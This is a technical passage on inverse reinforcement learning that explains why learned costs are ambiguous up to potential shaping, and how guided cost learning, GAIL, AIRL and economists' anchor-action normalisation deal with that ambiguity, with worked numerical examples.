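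Gleave and Toyer show that this formula matches soft-optimal behaviour only if the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. When the dynamics are random, it treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them at an extra cost. If a short cut succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in disaster, the formula treats success as available for an extra cost of log 2 (about 0.69), which makes the short cut look far too attractive.

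The cost network learns by maximum likelihood, which here means minimising

L = (average cost of the demonstrated paths) + log Z.

Lowering the first term gives the demonstrated paths a low cost. The second term keeps the network from assigning a low cost to every path, because Z grows as the costs of other paths fall.

Nobody can sum exp(−c(τ)) over every possible motion of a robot arm, so Finn and colleagues estimate the total, Z, from samples. They draw M paths from some distribution q and average exp(−c(τ))/q(τ). Dividing by q corrects for drawing some paths more often than others. If q picked the two routes in the example equally often, the average would approach ½(e⁻²/0.5 + e⁻³/0.5), again 0.185.

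The estimate is poor if q rarely produces low-cost paths, since those contribute most to Z. The best q is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which depends on the very cost that the network is trying to learn. Guided cost learning therefore improves the two together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting paths to those from earlier rounds.
2. Update the cost network to reduce L, using the demonstrations and all the sampled paths.
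3. Improve the controller under the new cost, with a bonus for entropy, and repeat.

In the third step, the algorithm fits linear models of the dynamics around the latest paths and limits how far the controller can change in one round. It does not need a model of the robot in advance. Most early IRL methods solved the whole control problem again after every change to the cost, whereas guided cost learning makes only a small improvement to the controller each time and produces both a cost and a controller by the end.

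Finn and colleagues found that with small batches they also had to include demonstrations among the samples. Otherwise, L could fall without limit, because the network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrated paths and an estimate of Z based only on other paths would not reflect the change.

The paper's introduction mentions cost shaping once, as a technique engineers often use when designing costs for complex problems, and cites the 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Later in the same paragraph, it calls the inverse problem underdefined because "many costs induce the same behavior". The theorem describes a large family of such costs, but the main text never connects the two remarks. A year later, Fu and colleagues, including Levine, identified shaping as the remaining ambiguity.

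### Why the likelihood is the same for shaped costs

The connection takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose every path starts in the same state and ends in the same state. Without discounting, the shaping terms along any path cancel as before, except at its two ends, so

c′(τ) = c(τ) + Φ(end) − Φ(start) = c(τ) + K,

where K is the same for every path, however many steps it has. Each term exp(−c(τ)) is therefore multiplied by e^(−K), and so is their sum Z. The factor cancels in the ratio exp(−c(τ))/Z, and every path keeps its old probability.

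In the example, setting Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = 5 changes the three step costs to 6, −9 and −2. The totals become −3 and −2, and Z rises from 0.185 to 27.5, but the probability of "long" is still 73%.

The same cancellation occurs in L, because shaping raises the average cost of the demonstrations by K and lowers log Z by K. It also occurs in the sampled estimate, because every sampled term shrinks by the same factor whatever q is. Neither more demonstrations nor more samples will favour the true cost over a shaped one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a corresponding result for discounted problems, where the likelihood is flat along every shaping direction.

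Real robot movements vary in where they start and end. Different starting states cause no difficulty if each has its own normalising constant, since Φ(start) then still cancels. Different end states matter more, because a path that ends where the potential is high becomes less likely. The data therefore carry some information about the potential at the end states, although any potential that is constant across them still cancels.

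The networks in the experiments could represent many shaped costs, at least approximately. Their cost was a flexible function of the robot's state plus a fixed penalty on torque, and the state included velocities. Over one 0.05-second step, a potential that depends on position changes by roughly its slope times the velocity times 0.05, and this product is a function of the state.

To check that the method could recover a true cost, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a simulated point mass from known distributions and measured the divergence between the learned paths and the true ones. The divergence was small when the method used both the entropy bonus and the division by q. Without the entropy bonus, the paths had no variation, and without the division by q, they had too much. These findings are useful for understanding the controller, but comparing paths doesn't test the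 cost, since a heavily shaped cost would score just as well.

### The two regularisers

The likelihood is not the only thing that guided cost learning optimises. Finn and colleagues add two regularisers, which are penalties that steer the network towards some costs and away from others. One penalises changes in the slope of the cost along a path:

[(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]², summed over the path.

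The penalty is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. Its purpose is to remove rapid fluctuations, which are often a sign of overfitting and make the cost harder to optimise again later.

The other regulariser applies to the demonstrations and suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal. Finn and colleagues describe its purpose as making the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, on the grounds that a person doing such a task usually makes steady progress. The printed formula is more lenient:

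[max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]², summed over the path.

This penalises only a rise of more than 1 from one step to the next.

Unlike the likelihood, both penalties can change when the cost is shaped. Take a demonstration with four steps that really cost 2 each. Shaping with potentials of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 at the three intermediate states gives the second row below, and potentials of 1.5, 0 and 1.5 give the third:

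| Step costs | Total | Penalty for changes in slope | Penalty for rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5, 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 8 | 72 | 4 |

The regularisers penalise the jagged cost but treat the other two equally. A penalty that strictly required a steady fall would favour the second row, even though this demonstrator minds every step equally. Where the likelihood is flat, the regularisers select a cost based on convenience.

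An engineer who wants a working controller can reasonably choose a cost function for convenience. In simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, the slope penalty improved performance in all four settings tested, and the penalty for rises improved it in three. Without the slope penalty, the robot never got the peg into the hole.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues then tried the method on a PR2 robot, which had to place a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People guided the arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The plate task counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. A hand-designed cost made the robot too aggressive, and it cracked a plate. For pouring, the researchers put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and measured the share that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup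 positions.

They tested the controller that the method had learned alongside the cost. They also tested whether the finished cost was good enough to train a new controller, and compared both with an earlier sampling method, relative entropy IRL:

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Controller learned with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
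| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The plate results strongly support ignoring the ambiguity. The robot put the plate in the right slot every time, even though nobody knew whether the network had found the demonstrators' real cost. The learned controller also did well in the pouring task, but the learned cost was much less useful without that controller.

Finn and colleagues attribute the drop from 84.7% to 34% to learned costs that hold only locally, rather than to shaping. They found that, for complex movements, these costs explain the demonstrations only in the region that the sampled paths cover. The demonstrations also showed only a small part of the possible variation in the task. Learning the cost while practising on a new cup position gives the algorithm extra information about what separates success from failure there, which they suggest reduces overfitting. They add that no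 earlier sampling method in their comparisons learned a good global cost for these tasks either.

The difference between the tasks fits this explanation. In the plate task, the cost network received the gripper's position relative to the target, so its inputs for a new slot were much like those for an old one. In the pouring task, the network had to infer the cup's position from camera image features.

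The theory of shaping does not predict the drop either. Moving a cup changes the starting state but not the dynamics, and under the same dynamics an exactly shaped cost has the same optimal policy as the original cost from every starting state. Shaping could still have contributed indirectly, by making the cost harder for a local search method to optimise from scratch. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because the human demonstrators' true cost is unknown, so nobody can check whether the learned cost differs from it by a potential.

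Finn and colleagues' practical advice is to keep the policy and discard the cost.

### Imitation without a cost

An engineer who plans to discard the cost might prefer not to recover it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the actions they produce, and ask why anyone should then spend computation on learning a cost.

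Ho and Ermon's answer uses a policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. No two policies have the same occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon prove that if IRL neither restricts nor penalizes the cost, then training a policy on any cost that IRL could return gives exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

In the proof, the costs are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that the learner's occupancy measure match the demonstrator's. On the grid of 16 squares with 4 moves in each, there are 64 numbers to match. But visits to each square must balance arrivals and the starting probability, which gives 16 equations that every policy satisfies. Only 48 of the 64 matching conditions are therefore independent, which leaves 16 degrees of freedom in the multipliers. These are the same 16 unknowns that potential shaping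 leaves open. An imitator doesn't need to resolve them, because it only needs to match the occupancy measure.

Matching every number exactly is impractical with a limited set of demonstrations, because most states and actions never appear in them. Ho and Ermon's algorithm instead trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The learner treats the logarithm of the discriminator's output as a cost and adjusts its policy to behave more like the demonstrator. The two updates alternate, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

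Fu and colleagues note that once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which makes it useless as a reward. Used as a cost, it is constant, so it fits any behaviour without explaining it, yet the policy trained with it may be excellent.

Guided cost learning has a similar structure. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that it is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator contains the learned cost and also receives the probability that the policy gives to each path. This discriminator also ends up doing no better than chance, but the cost inside it still describes the demonstrations and remains available after training, although it is still ambiguous up to shaping.

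Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks and compared it with behavioural cloning, a common alternative that trains a policy directly to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. With cloning, a small mistake can take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes further mistakes. In the hardest task, a walking humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while the adversarial method matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task, and the adversarial method required about as much practice in the environment as training the original demonstrator had.

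Fu and colleagues designed their method to recover a reusable reward, but it performed only about as well as Ho and Ermon's when the environment stayed the same.

### How far the view holds today

For imitation in an unchanged environment, the theoretical case for leaving the ambiguity alone is stronger than it was in 2016. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behavioural cloning is a form of IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. An engineer who clones a policy therefore chooses one of the shaped costs without noticing, and this choice does not make the imitation worse.

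They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the divergence between the learned and demonstrated paths falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL fell in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations now reduce the bound to a quarter instead of a half. The weights do not need to be identifiable. The measure of error in the weights does not count changes that leave behaviour the same, so the ambiguity does not slow imitation.

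In practice, problems can arise when someone keeps the cost to train a new policy later. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used the final rewards from a standard adversarial method to train simulated walking robots from scratch in the same environment as the demonstrations. This should have worked in principle, but a four-legged robot ended with a negative score, and three other robots stopped improving before they reached the demonstrator's level.

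Sapora and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how modern methods train. Older algorithms computed a full policy for each candidate reward, so they constantly checked that the reward could train one. Modern algorithms take small steps, so their reward only has to guide the current learner from where it already is, and it may guide a beginner poorly. Guided cost learning also takes small steps, which may be another reason for the pouring result. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found similar failures with rewards learned from people's preferences, and warned that researchers can miss them by testing only the policy trained alongside the reward.

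Sapora and colleagues improved the results considerably without choosing a potential. They kept the paths of all earlier learners as training data, averaged several discriminators and sometimes restarted the policy during training. Some robots still learned slowly, which they attribute to poor shaping. Shaping can turn a reward that is easy to learn from into a very hard one without changing its score under the standard training objective.

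Sapora and colleagues then used the ambiguity to search for the potential that made training fastest, since shaping does not change the best policy. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 potentials at a time for 300 generations, and the resulting rewards trained two of the four robots to match or outperform the demonstrator. The search takes far more practice than a single training run, so they recommend it mainly where a simulator that needs little compute can replace the real environment.

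## Restricting the cost to states alone

An engineer who plans to reuse a learned cost in a new environment needs to remove the unknown potential. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues, was the first prominent attempt to do this for costs learned with deep neural networks. It makes the learned cost depend only on the current state. Such a cost usually cannot represent the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which also depends on the next state.

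Restricting the cost to states suits many tasks. For example, a delivery robot should get a parcel to the right door, and a cost on the parcel's position captures that aim regardless of the building's layout or the robot's motors. The restriction also requires no extra evidence, since one demonstrator in one environment can be enough.

### The discriminator

Like Ho and Ermon's method, AIRL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, but its discriminator has a special form. For a step from s to s′ with action a, it estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as

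D = exp(−f)/(exp(−f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the learner's current policy, and f is a function of the step that the discriminator has to learn. (Fu and colleagues work with rewards, so their f has the opposite sign.) Each round has three stages:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the paths.
2. The discriminator adjusts f to make D high for the demonstrator's steps and low for the learner's.
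3. The learner improves its policy, with log(1 − D) − log D as the cost of each step.

Putting the formula for D into that cost gives f + log π(a|s). The average of log π(a|s) over the learner's actions is minus the entropy of its choices. The learner therefore minimises expected f minus entropy, which is the soft-optimal objective with cost f and λ = 1.

In the three-state example, suppose the demonstrator takes "long" 75% of the time and the learner starts at 50%. If both visit A equally often, 60% of the "long" steps and a third of the "short" steps come from the demonstrator. The discriminator matches these shares by setting f to 0.29 for "long" and 1.39 for "short". The learner's costs are then −0.41 and 0.69, so it shifts towards "long". Once it also takes "long" 75% of the time, D is 0.5 and the learner's cost is zero for both actions, but f is still 0.29 for "long" and 1.39 for "short".

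In general, D = 0.5 means that exp(−f) = π(a|s), so f = −log π(a|s), the shaped cost described earlier. This equals Q(s, a) − w(s), the negative of the advantage function. Because f rates each action by where that action led in the original environment, it may fail in a new one.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar discriminator for whole paths in 2016. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, the training signal was so noisy that the method worked on only the simplest of four control tasks, which is why AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps. Kang explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the single-step version does not follow strictly from the whole-path one. It is justified because it leads to the right updates for both f and the policy.

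### Splitting off the potential

To separate the cost from the shaping, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to be the cost and h the potential. The engineer trains two function approximators together, one for each, then keeps g and discards h.

Suppose that the true cost c(s) depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action leads to a single next state s′. Then Q(s, a) = c(s) + γw(s′), and the f that the discriminator should reach is

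−log π(a|s) = c(s) + γw(s′) − w(s).

This has the required form, with g = c and h = w. Here h captures the soft cost-to-go, which would otherwise distort the learned cost.

The split of f into g and h can be unique only if g depends on the state alone. Kang points out that if g could also depend on the action, any h would work, because setting g(s, a) = −log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) would always give the right f.

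To see when it is unique, let Δ = h − w be the error in the potential and δ = g − c the error in the cost. Subtracting one formula for f from the other gives

δ(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every possible step. The left side does not depend on the action, so Δ must have the same value in every state that can follow s. If these equalities connect all the states, Δ is a constant k. The error in the cost is then (1 − γ)k everywhere, which is harmless when every path goes on for ever.

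### Decomposability

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If one state is linked to a second and the second is linked to a third, then the first is also linked to the third. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked to each other.

A corridor of three rooms can meet this condition or fail it, depending on whether the agent may stay where it is:

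| Current room | Possible next rooms, staying allowed | Possible next rooms, staying not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |

If the agent is allowed to stay where it is, it can go from room 2 to any of the three rooms, so all three are linked. If it has to move, it can go from room 2 only to room 1 or room 3, so those two are linked to each other, but room 2 isn't linked to either of them.

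In the second case, Δ can be 10 in rooms 1 and 3 and zero in room 2. This raises the cost of the end rooms by 10 and lowers the cost of the middle room by 9. Behaviour stays the same because the agent has to alternate between the middle and the ends. If every room really costs 1, AIRL might therefore learn costs of 11, −8 and 11. An agent that uses these costs in a corridor where it can stay put will go to the middle room and stay there.

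According to Cao and colleagues, the condition fails when there are two sets of states, the second not containing every state, such that the agent is in the second set exactly when it was in the first one step earlier. A grid on which every move goes to an adjacent square fails the condition, with the dark and light squares of a chessboard as the two sets. The three-state example also fails, because no state leads back to A and so the cost of being in A never affects a choice. Fu and colleagues suggest meeting the condition by letting the agent stay in place in every state of an environment where it can get from any state to any other.

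### The two theorems

Fu and colleagues call a learned cost disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true cost under every dynamics in some set. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes a state-only true cost and decomposable dynamics. If IRL then finds a state-only cost that produces the optimal policy in the original environment, that cost is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. In the proof, they argue that it can differ from the true cost only by a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for costs on states and actions, the observer has to know the cost up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping, to use it in new environments.

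Theorem 5.2 is the converse result that a cost disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses a hall with two side rooms. Leaving the good room has a cost of −1, and leaving the bad room has a cost of 1. Shaping can move these costs to the actions that lead into the rooms, and the agent will still keep visiting the good room. If someone then swaps the doors, an agent with the shaped cost keeps using the same door and so repeatedly enters the bad room.

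According to the appendix, Theorem 5.2 assumes that the true cost depends only on the state. Without that assumption the theorem would be false, because the true cost always leads to the right policy, so a true cost that depended on actions would be a counterexample. The theorem is therefore a good reason to restrict the learned cost to states when we already know that the true cost has this form, but it isn't evidence that the true cost does.

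### Experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent received a reward of 1 for taking any action in one particular state. With a state-only cost, AIRL recovered the true cost up to a constant. With a cost on states and actions, it recovered a shaped advantage function. They then randomly changed the transition probabilities and used each cost to compute a new policy. The policy from the state-only cost performed as well as the one from the true cost, while the policy from the state-action cost did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

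They also ran two harder transfer tests. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went around a wall on the left, but in the test the way around was on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to run forwards, and the test disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The scores below are totals of the true reward, averaged over five runs, so higher is better:

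| What the new policy used | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL cost on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL cost on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Whole-path method, cost on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Ho and Ermon's policy, carried over unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only cost did almost as well as the true reward, while the cost on states and actions encouraged the agent to repeat its old route, which was now blocked. With the state-only cost, the disabled ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Every other method failed to move it forwards, but its score was still less than half of that achieved with the true reward.

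The third row shows that restricting the cost to states does not help if the underlying method learns badly, since the whole-path method did not perform well even in the original environments. Two training details may also have helped AIRL. Its cost was a linear function of its inputs, and only h used a neural network, so the cost had less room for shaping than the state-only restriction would imply. The discriminator also trained on paths from the previous 20 rounds, so that the final cost would not fit only the latest policy.

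The restriction lowers AIRL's score when the environment stays the same. On the simulated running task Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a cost on states and actions but only 891.9 with a state-only cost, compared with 1,811.2 for the demonstrator. On the intact ant the drop was smaller, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. Part of the difference may arise because running tasks of this kind usually include a penalty for effort, which a state-only cost cannot represent.

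### When the true cost depends on actions

Effort, fuel and wear depend on what the agent does as well as where it is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection from economics, where people's utilities nearly always depend on their actions. Examples include the price a shopper pays to buy something and the cost to a worker of changing jobs.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal that no state-only cost fits. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. A state-only cost can explain a soft-optimal policy if and only if some function w satisfies

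λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ(E[w(s′) | s, b] − E[w(s′) | s, a])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. The current state costs the same whichever action the agent takes, so any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. On the grid of 16 squares with 4 moves, this amounts to 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and most policies do not satisfy them.

No state-only cost can reproduce the behavior of a driver who, on average, corrects half of any error in the lane. If only the car's position mattered and steering were free, the driver would choose the next position with the same probabilities from anywhere on the road. On average, the car would then return to the same place in a single step, however far off it had been. Correcting only half of the error is therefore evidence that steering has a cost.

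In smaller problems, a state-only cost can fit perfectly even when it is the wrong model. The true costs in the three-state example are 1 for "long", 3 for "short" and 1 for leaving B, so the cost at A depends on the action. The condition there is a single equation, 1.1 = 0.9 × (w(G) − w(B)), which gives w(B) = −1.22 when w(G) = 0. An observer who assumes a state-only cost concludes that the demonstrator likes being in B, but the demonstrator actually dislikes B, and "short" simply has a high cost.

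The mistake has no effect until the dynamics change. Suppose "short" now leads to B and "long" leads straight to G, with the cost of each action unchanged. The true totals are 3.9 for "short" and 1 for "long", so the demonstrator would take "short" about 5% of the time. An agent with the state-only cost would take it 75% of the time to reach B.

If no state-only cost fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing w by least squares, which in a certain sense makes the resulting cost depend on the action as little as possible. The observer can see from the remaining action-dependent part how badly the state-only assumption fails.

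### Random dynamics

The proof that AIRL recovers the true cost assumes deterministic dynamics. Theorem 5.1 does not mention this assumption, but its proof needs something like it to conclude that all the states that can follow s have the same error Δ. If outcomes are random, only the expected error has to be the same for each action.

In an environment with three states, X, Y and Z, a demonstrator can choose between two actions. From every state, "gamble" leads to X or Y with equal probability and "safe" leads to Z. All three states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable. Lowering the cost of X by 1 and raising the cost of Y by 1 doesn't change the expected cost of the next state for either action, so behaviour stays the same. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator prefers X to Y, even though the cost depends only on the state.

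Suppose that at least one state-only cost fits the policy. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then identify the true one up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, from each state, is the same for every action. In the environment above, the function that is −1 in X, 1 in Y and zero in Z violates this condition, because its expected next value is zero for both actions. Adding a third action that led to X three times out of four and otherwise to Y would rule out this function.

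Decomposability is the exact condition when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Cao and colleagues add that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely how the choice of actions matters, and that on some readings Fu and colleagues' condition is too weak. The simplest counterexample is an environment with one action that can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so watching it reveals nothing about the cost.

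Their condition also helps explain why AIRL succeeded in the 16-state problems, whose transition probabilities were random. With four actions, each state imposes three equations, so a function with 16 values must satisfy 48 equations. With random probabilities, only constant functions will satisfy them all, barring a coincidence.

Random outcomes create a second difficulty for the discriminator. On the icy track, where "short" sometimes leads to B instead of G, f should be the same whether or not the agent slips, because the demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome. But γh(s′) takes one value at G and usually another at B, so the restricted f cannot be right for both. Fu and colleagues treat f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average over the next states predicted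 by a learned dynamics model. This fixes the mismatch but does not determine whether the demonstrator prefers X to Y.

All of these results also need a soft-optimal demonstrator, whose action probabilities show the size of each preference. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a grid example in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square y and go through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Restricting the cost to states does not distinguish between these two explanations.

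### Disputes over AIRL's failures

Several later studies found that AIRL's costs transferred poorly, even with a stronger algorithm for training the policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), caused the poor transfer. They compared SAC, which reuses data from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus to the reward, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data.

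The experiments covered five transfers: three between mazes, one from the normal ant to the disabled one, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. With SAC inside AIRL, the learner imitated the demonstrator better, but the resulting cost transferred badly. The best combination used PPO inside AIRL to learn the cost and SAC to train the new policy. It performed well in all five tests and came close to a policy trained on the true reward. Costs saved at six points late in training also gave consistently good results, so the success did not depend on stopping at one particular point.

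Their explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They prove that the cost learned with SAC contains an extra term that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But they assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal while the learner is soft-optimal. If both are soft-optimal, as Fu and colleagues assume, the extra terms cancel and the cost has the usual form.

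*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a second paper from the same group, instead attributes the same pattern to SAC's reuse of old data, which makes its updates more variable and interferes with learning the cost. Both explanations predict that PPO will do better, so comparing PPO with SAC cannot distinguish between them.

Both papers also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's actions. If S is the number of states and I the identity matrix, the condition is

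rank(P − I) = S − 1.

This means constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value always equals their current value. By a standard result on Markov chains, this condition holds whenever all paths eventually end up in the same part of the environment, wherever they start.

The condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, although Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call it both. The corridor in which the agent has to move satisfies it, since every path keeps visiting all three rooms, yet costs of 1, 1, 1 and 11, −8, 11 produce the same behaviour. The condition fails because the cost is identified by the difference between where one action leads and where another leads, and averaging removes that difference from P.

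The first paper's counterexample to decomposability shows the opposite error. A middle state leads to itself or to either of two end states, each with probability one third, and the agent can never leave an end state. Decomposability holds but the rank condition fails, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the cost. But the matrix P is the same whether the three moves are separate actions or random outcomes of a single action. If they are separate actions, the demonstrator's indifference between them shows that all three states have the same cost-to-go, which determines the cost up to a constant. If they are outcomes of a single action, the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about the cost.

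Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also show that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, the matrix P − I had one singular value of zero and all the others were close to 1. They infer that poor transfer is due to the training algorithm and not to AIRL's design. This does not follow, because the rank condition does not guarantee that the cost is identifiable. The experiments do support the narrower claim that some of the reported failures came from the choice of training algorithm. They provide little evidence about costs on effort, since the aim in all five tests was to reach a place or run forwards.

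## Fixing the potential by a convention or a preference for simple costs

A state-only cost cannot represent effort, fuel or prices, so it is unsuitable for most economic questions. In dynamic discrete choice models, economists instead let costs depend on actions and treat the cost of one action, the anchor action, as known in every state. Machine learning researchers have more often used selection rules, which choose a decisive, small or simple cost from the candidates.

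### Why one known action is enough

Every cost that fits a soft-optimal policy has the form

c(s, a) = w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s, a] − λ log π(a|s),

where the soft cost-to-go w is the only unknown. Let a₀ be the anchor action and suppose it costs nothing in any state. Setting c(s, a₀) = 0 and rearranging gives

w(s) = γE[w(s′) | s, a₀] + λ log π(a₀|s).

This linear system has one equation and one unknown per state. It has exactly one solution, because the largest gap between two solutions would again be at most γ times itself and so must be zero. The first formula then gives the cost of every other action from w. If a₀ has a known cost other than zero, the analyst adds that cost to the right-hand side. Kang proves the same result for rewards and allows a₀ to differ between states.

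The equations work because the demonstrator could take a₀ forever at no cost but rarely does. It must therefore have better options, and the logarithm measures how much better they are.

As an example, suppose a café owner decides each month whether to trade or rest. The café starts the month open if the owner traded last month and closed otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, let the true costs be:

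| Café at the start of the month | Trade | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 (setting up) | 0 |
| Open | −0.5 (profit) | −2 (selling the equipment) |

A soft-optimal owner with these costs trades about 40% of the time when the café is closed and 75% of the time when it is open. An analyst who sees these percentages, and knows that resting costs 0 and −2, can write

w(closed) = 0.9w(closed) + log 0.6, so w(closed) = −5.11

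w(open) = −2 + 0.9 × (−5.11) + log 0.25 = −7.98.

The cost of setting up is then −5.11 + 0.9 × 7.98 − log 0.4 = 2.99, and the cost of trading in an open café is −7.98 + 0.9 × 7.98 − log 0.75 = −0.51. These are the true costs, apart from rounding.

### Normalisation or assumption

Suppose the analyst doesn't know that the owner can sell the equipment, and sets both costs of resting to zero. The same calculation gives a set-up cost of 1.2 instead of 3 and a monthly profit of 0.3 instead of 0.5. These costs reproduce the owner's behaviour perfectly, so the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from any amount of data on the owner's choices.

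An error in the anchor can also cause a larger error in the recovered costs. Suppose the analyst correctly sets the cost of resting in a closed café to zero, but uses trading as the anchor in an open one and estimates the monthly profit as 1, which is 0.5 too high. The recovered sale price is then 7 instead of 2, and the set-up cost is 7.5. An open café can trade forever, so the monthly error of 0.5 adds up to a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

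Only one of the two anchor costs is a matter of convention. Adding the same number to all four costs changes nothing, because the months never end, so the analyst can set the cost of resting in a closed café to zero. Setting the other cost of resting to zero as well is a factual claim that used equipment is worthless. With n states, the analyst can set one anchor cost by convention but has to know the other n − 1. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) normalises only a single payoff level for the whole game.

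Economists disagree about what to call the assumption. Kang calls it "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits perfectly.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) explains the disagreement with a test. An answer is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for all parameter values that are equivalent under the model. The café owner's choice probabilities pass this test, but the set-up cost does not. Percentage changes are especially risky because they depend on where zero is. In Gao's example, warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius but only 3.6% in kelvin.

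### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions depend on the anchor. They express every other payoff in terms of the anchor's payoffs and check whether the predicted behaviour changes as the anchor's payoffs vary. The café illustrates the difference between a fixed subsidy and a proportional one:

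| Analyst's assumption | Set-up cost | Monthly profit | Sale price | Chance of opening, subsidy of 1 | Chance of opening, subsidy of a third of the set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct anchor | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 51% |
| Equipment is worthless | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 51% | 44% |
| Monthly profit is 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 7 | 51% | 69% |

The three cost functions differ from each other by averaged potentials. A subsidy of 1 lowers every set-up cost by 1, so these differences don't change and all three functions still predict the same behaviour. A subsidy of one third takes 1 off a set-up cost of 3, 0.4 off a cost of 1.2, and 2.5 off a cost of 7.5. The differences are no longer averaged potentials, so the three functions predict different behaviour.

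By the same reasoning, an analyst with the wrong anchor can safely predict the effect of removing an action, provided the remaining actions still lead where they did before. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only linear changes to the payoffs that are safe whatever the dynamics are adding fixed amounts chosen in advance, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, and applying a common shift in level. Other changes, such as giving one group of people another group's costs for a single action, are generally unsafe, and changes to the dynamics are unsafe except in special cases.

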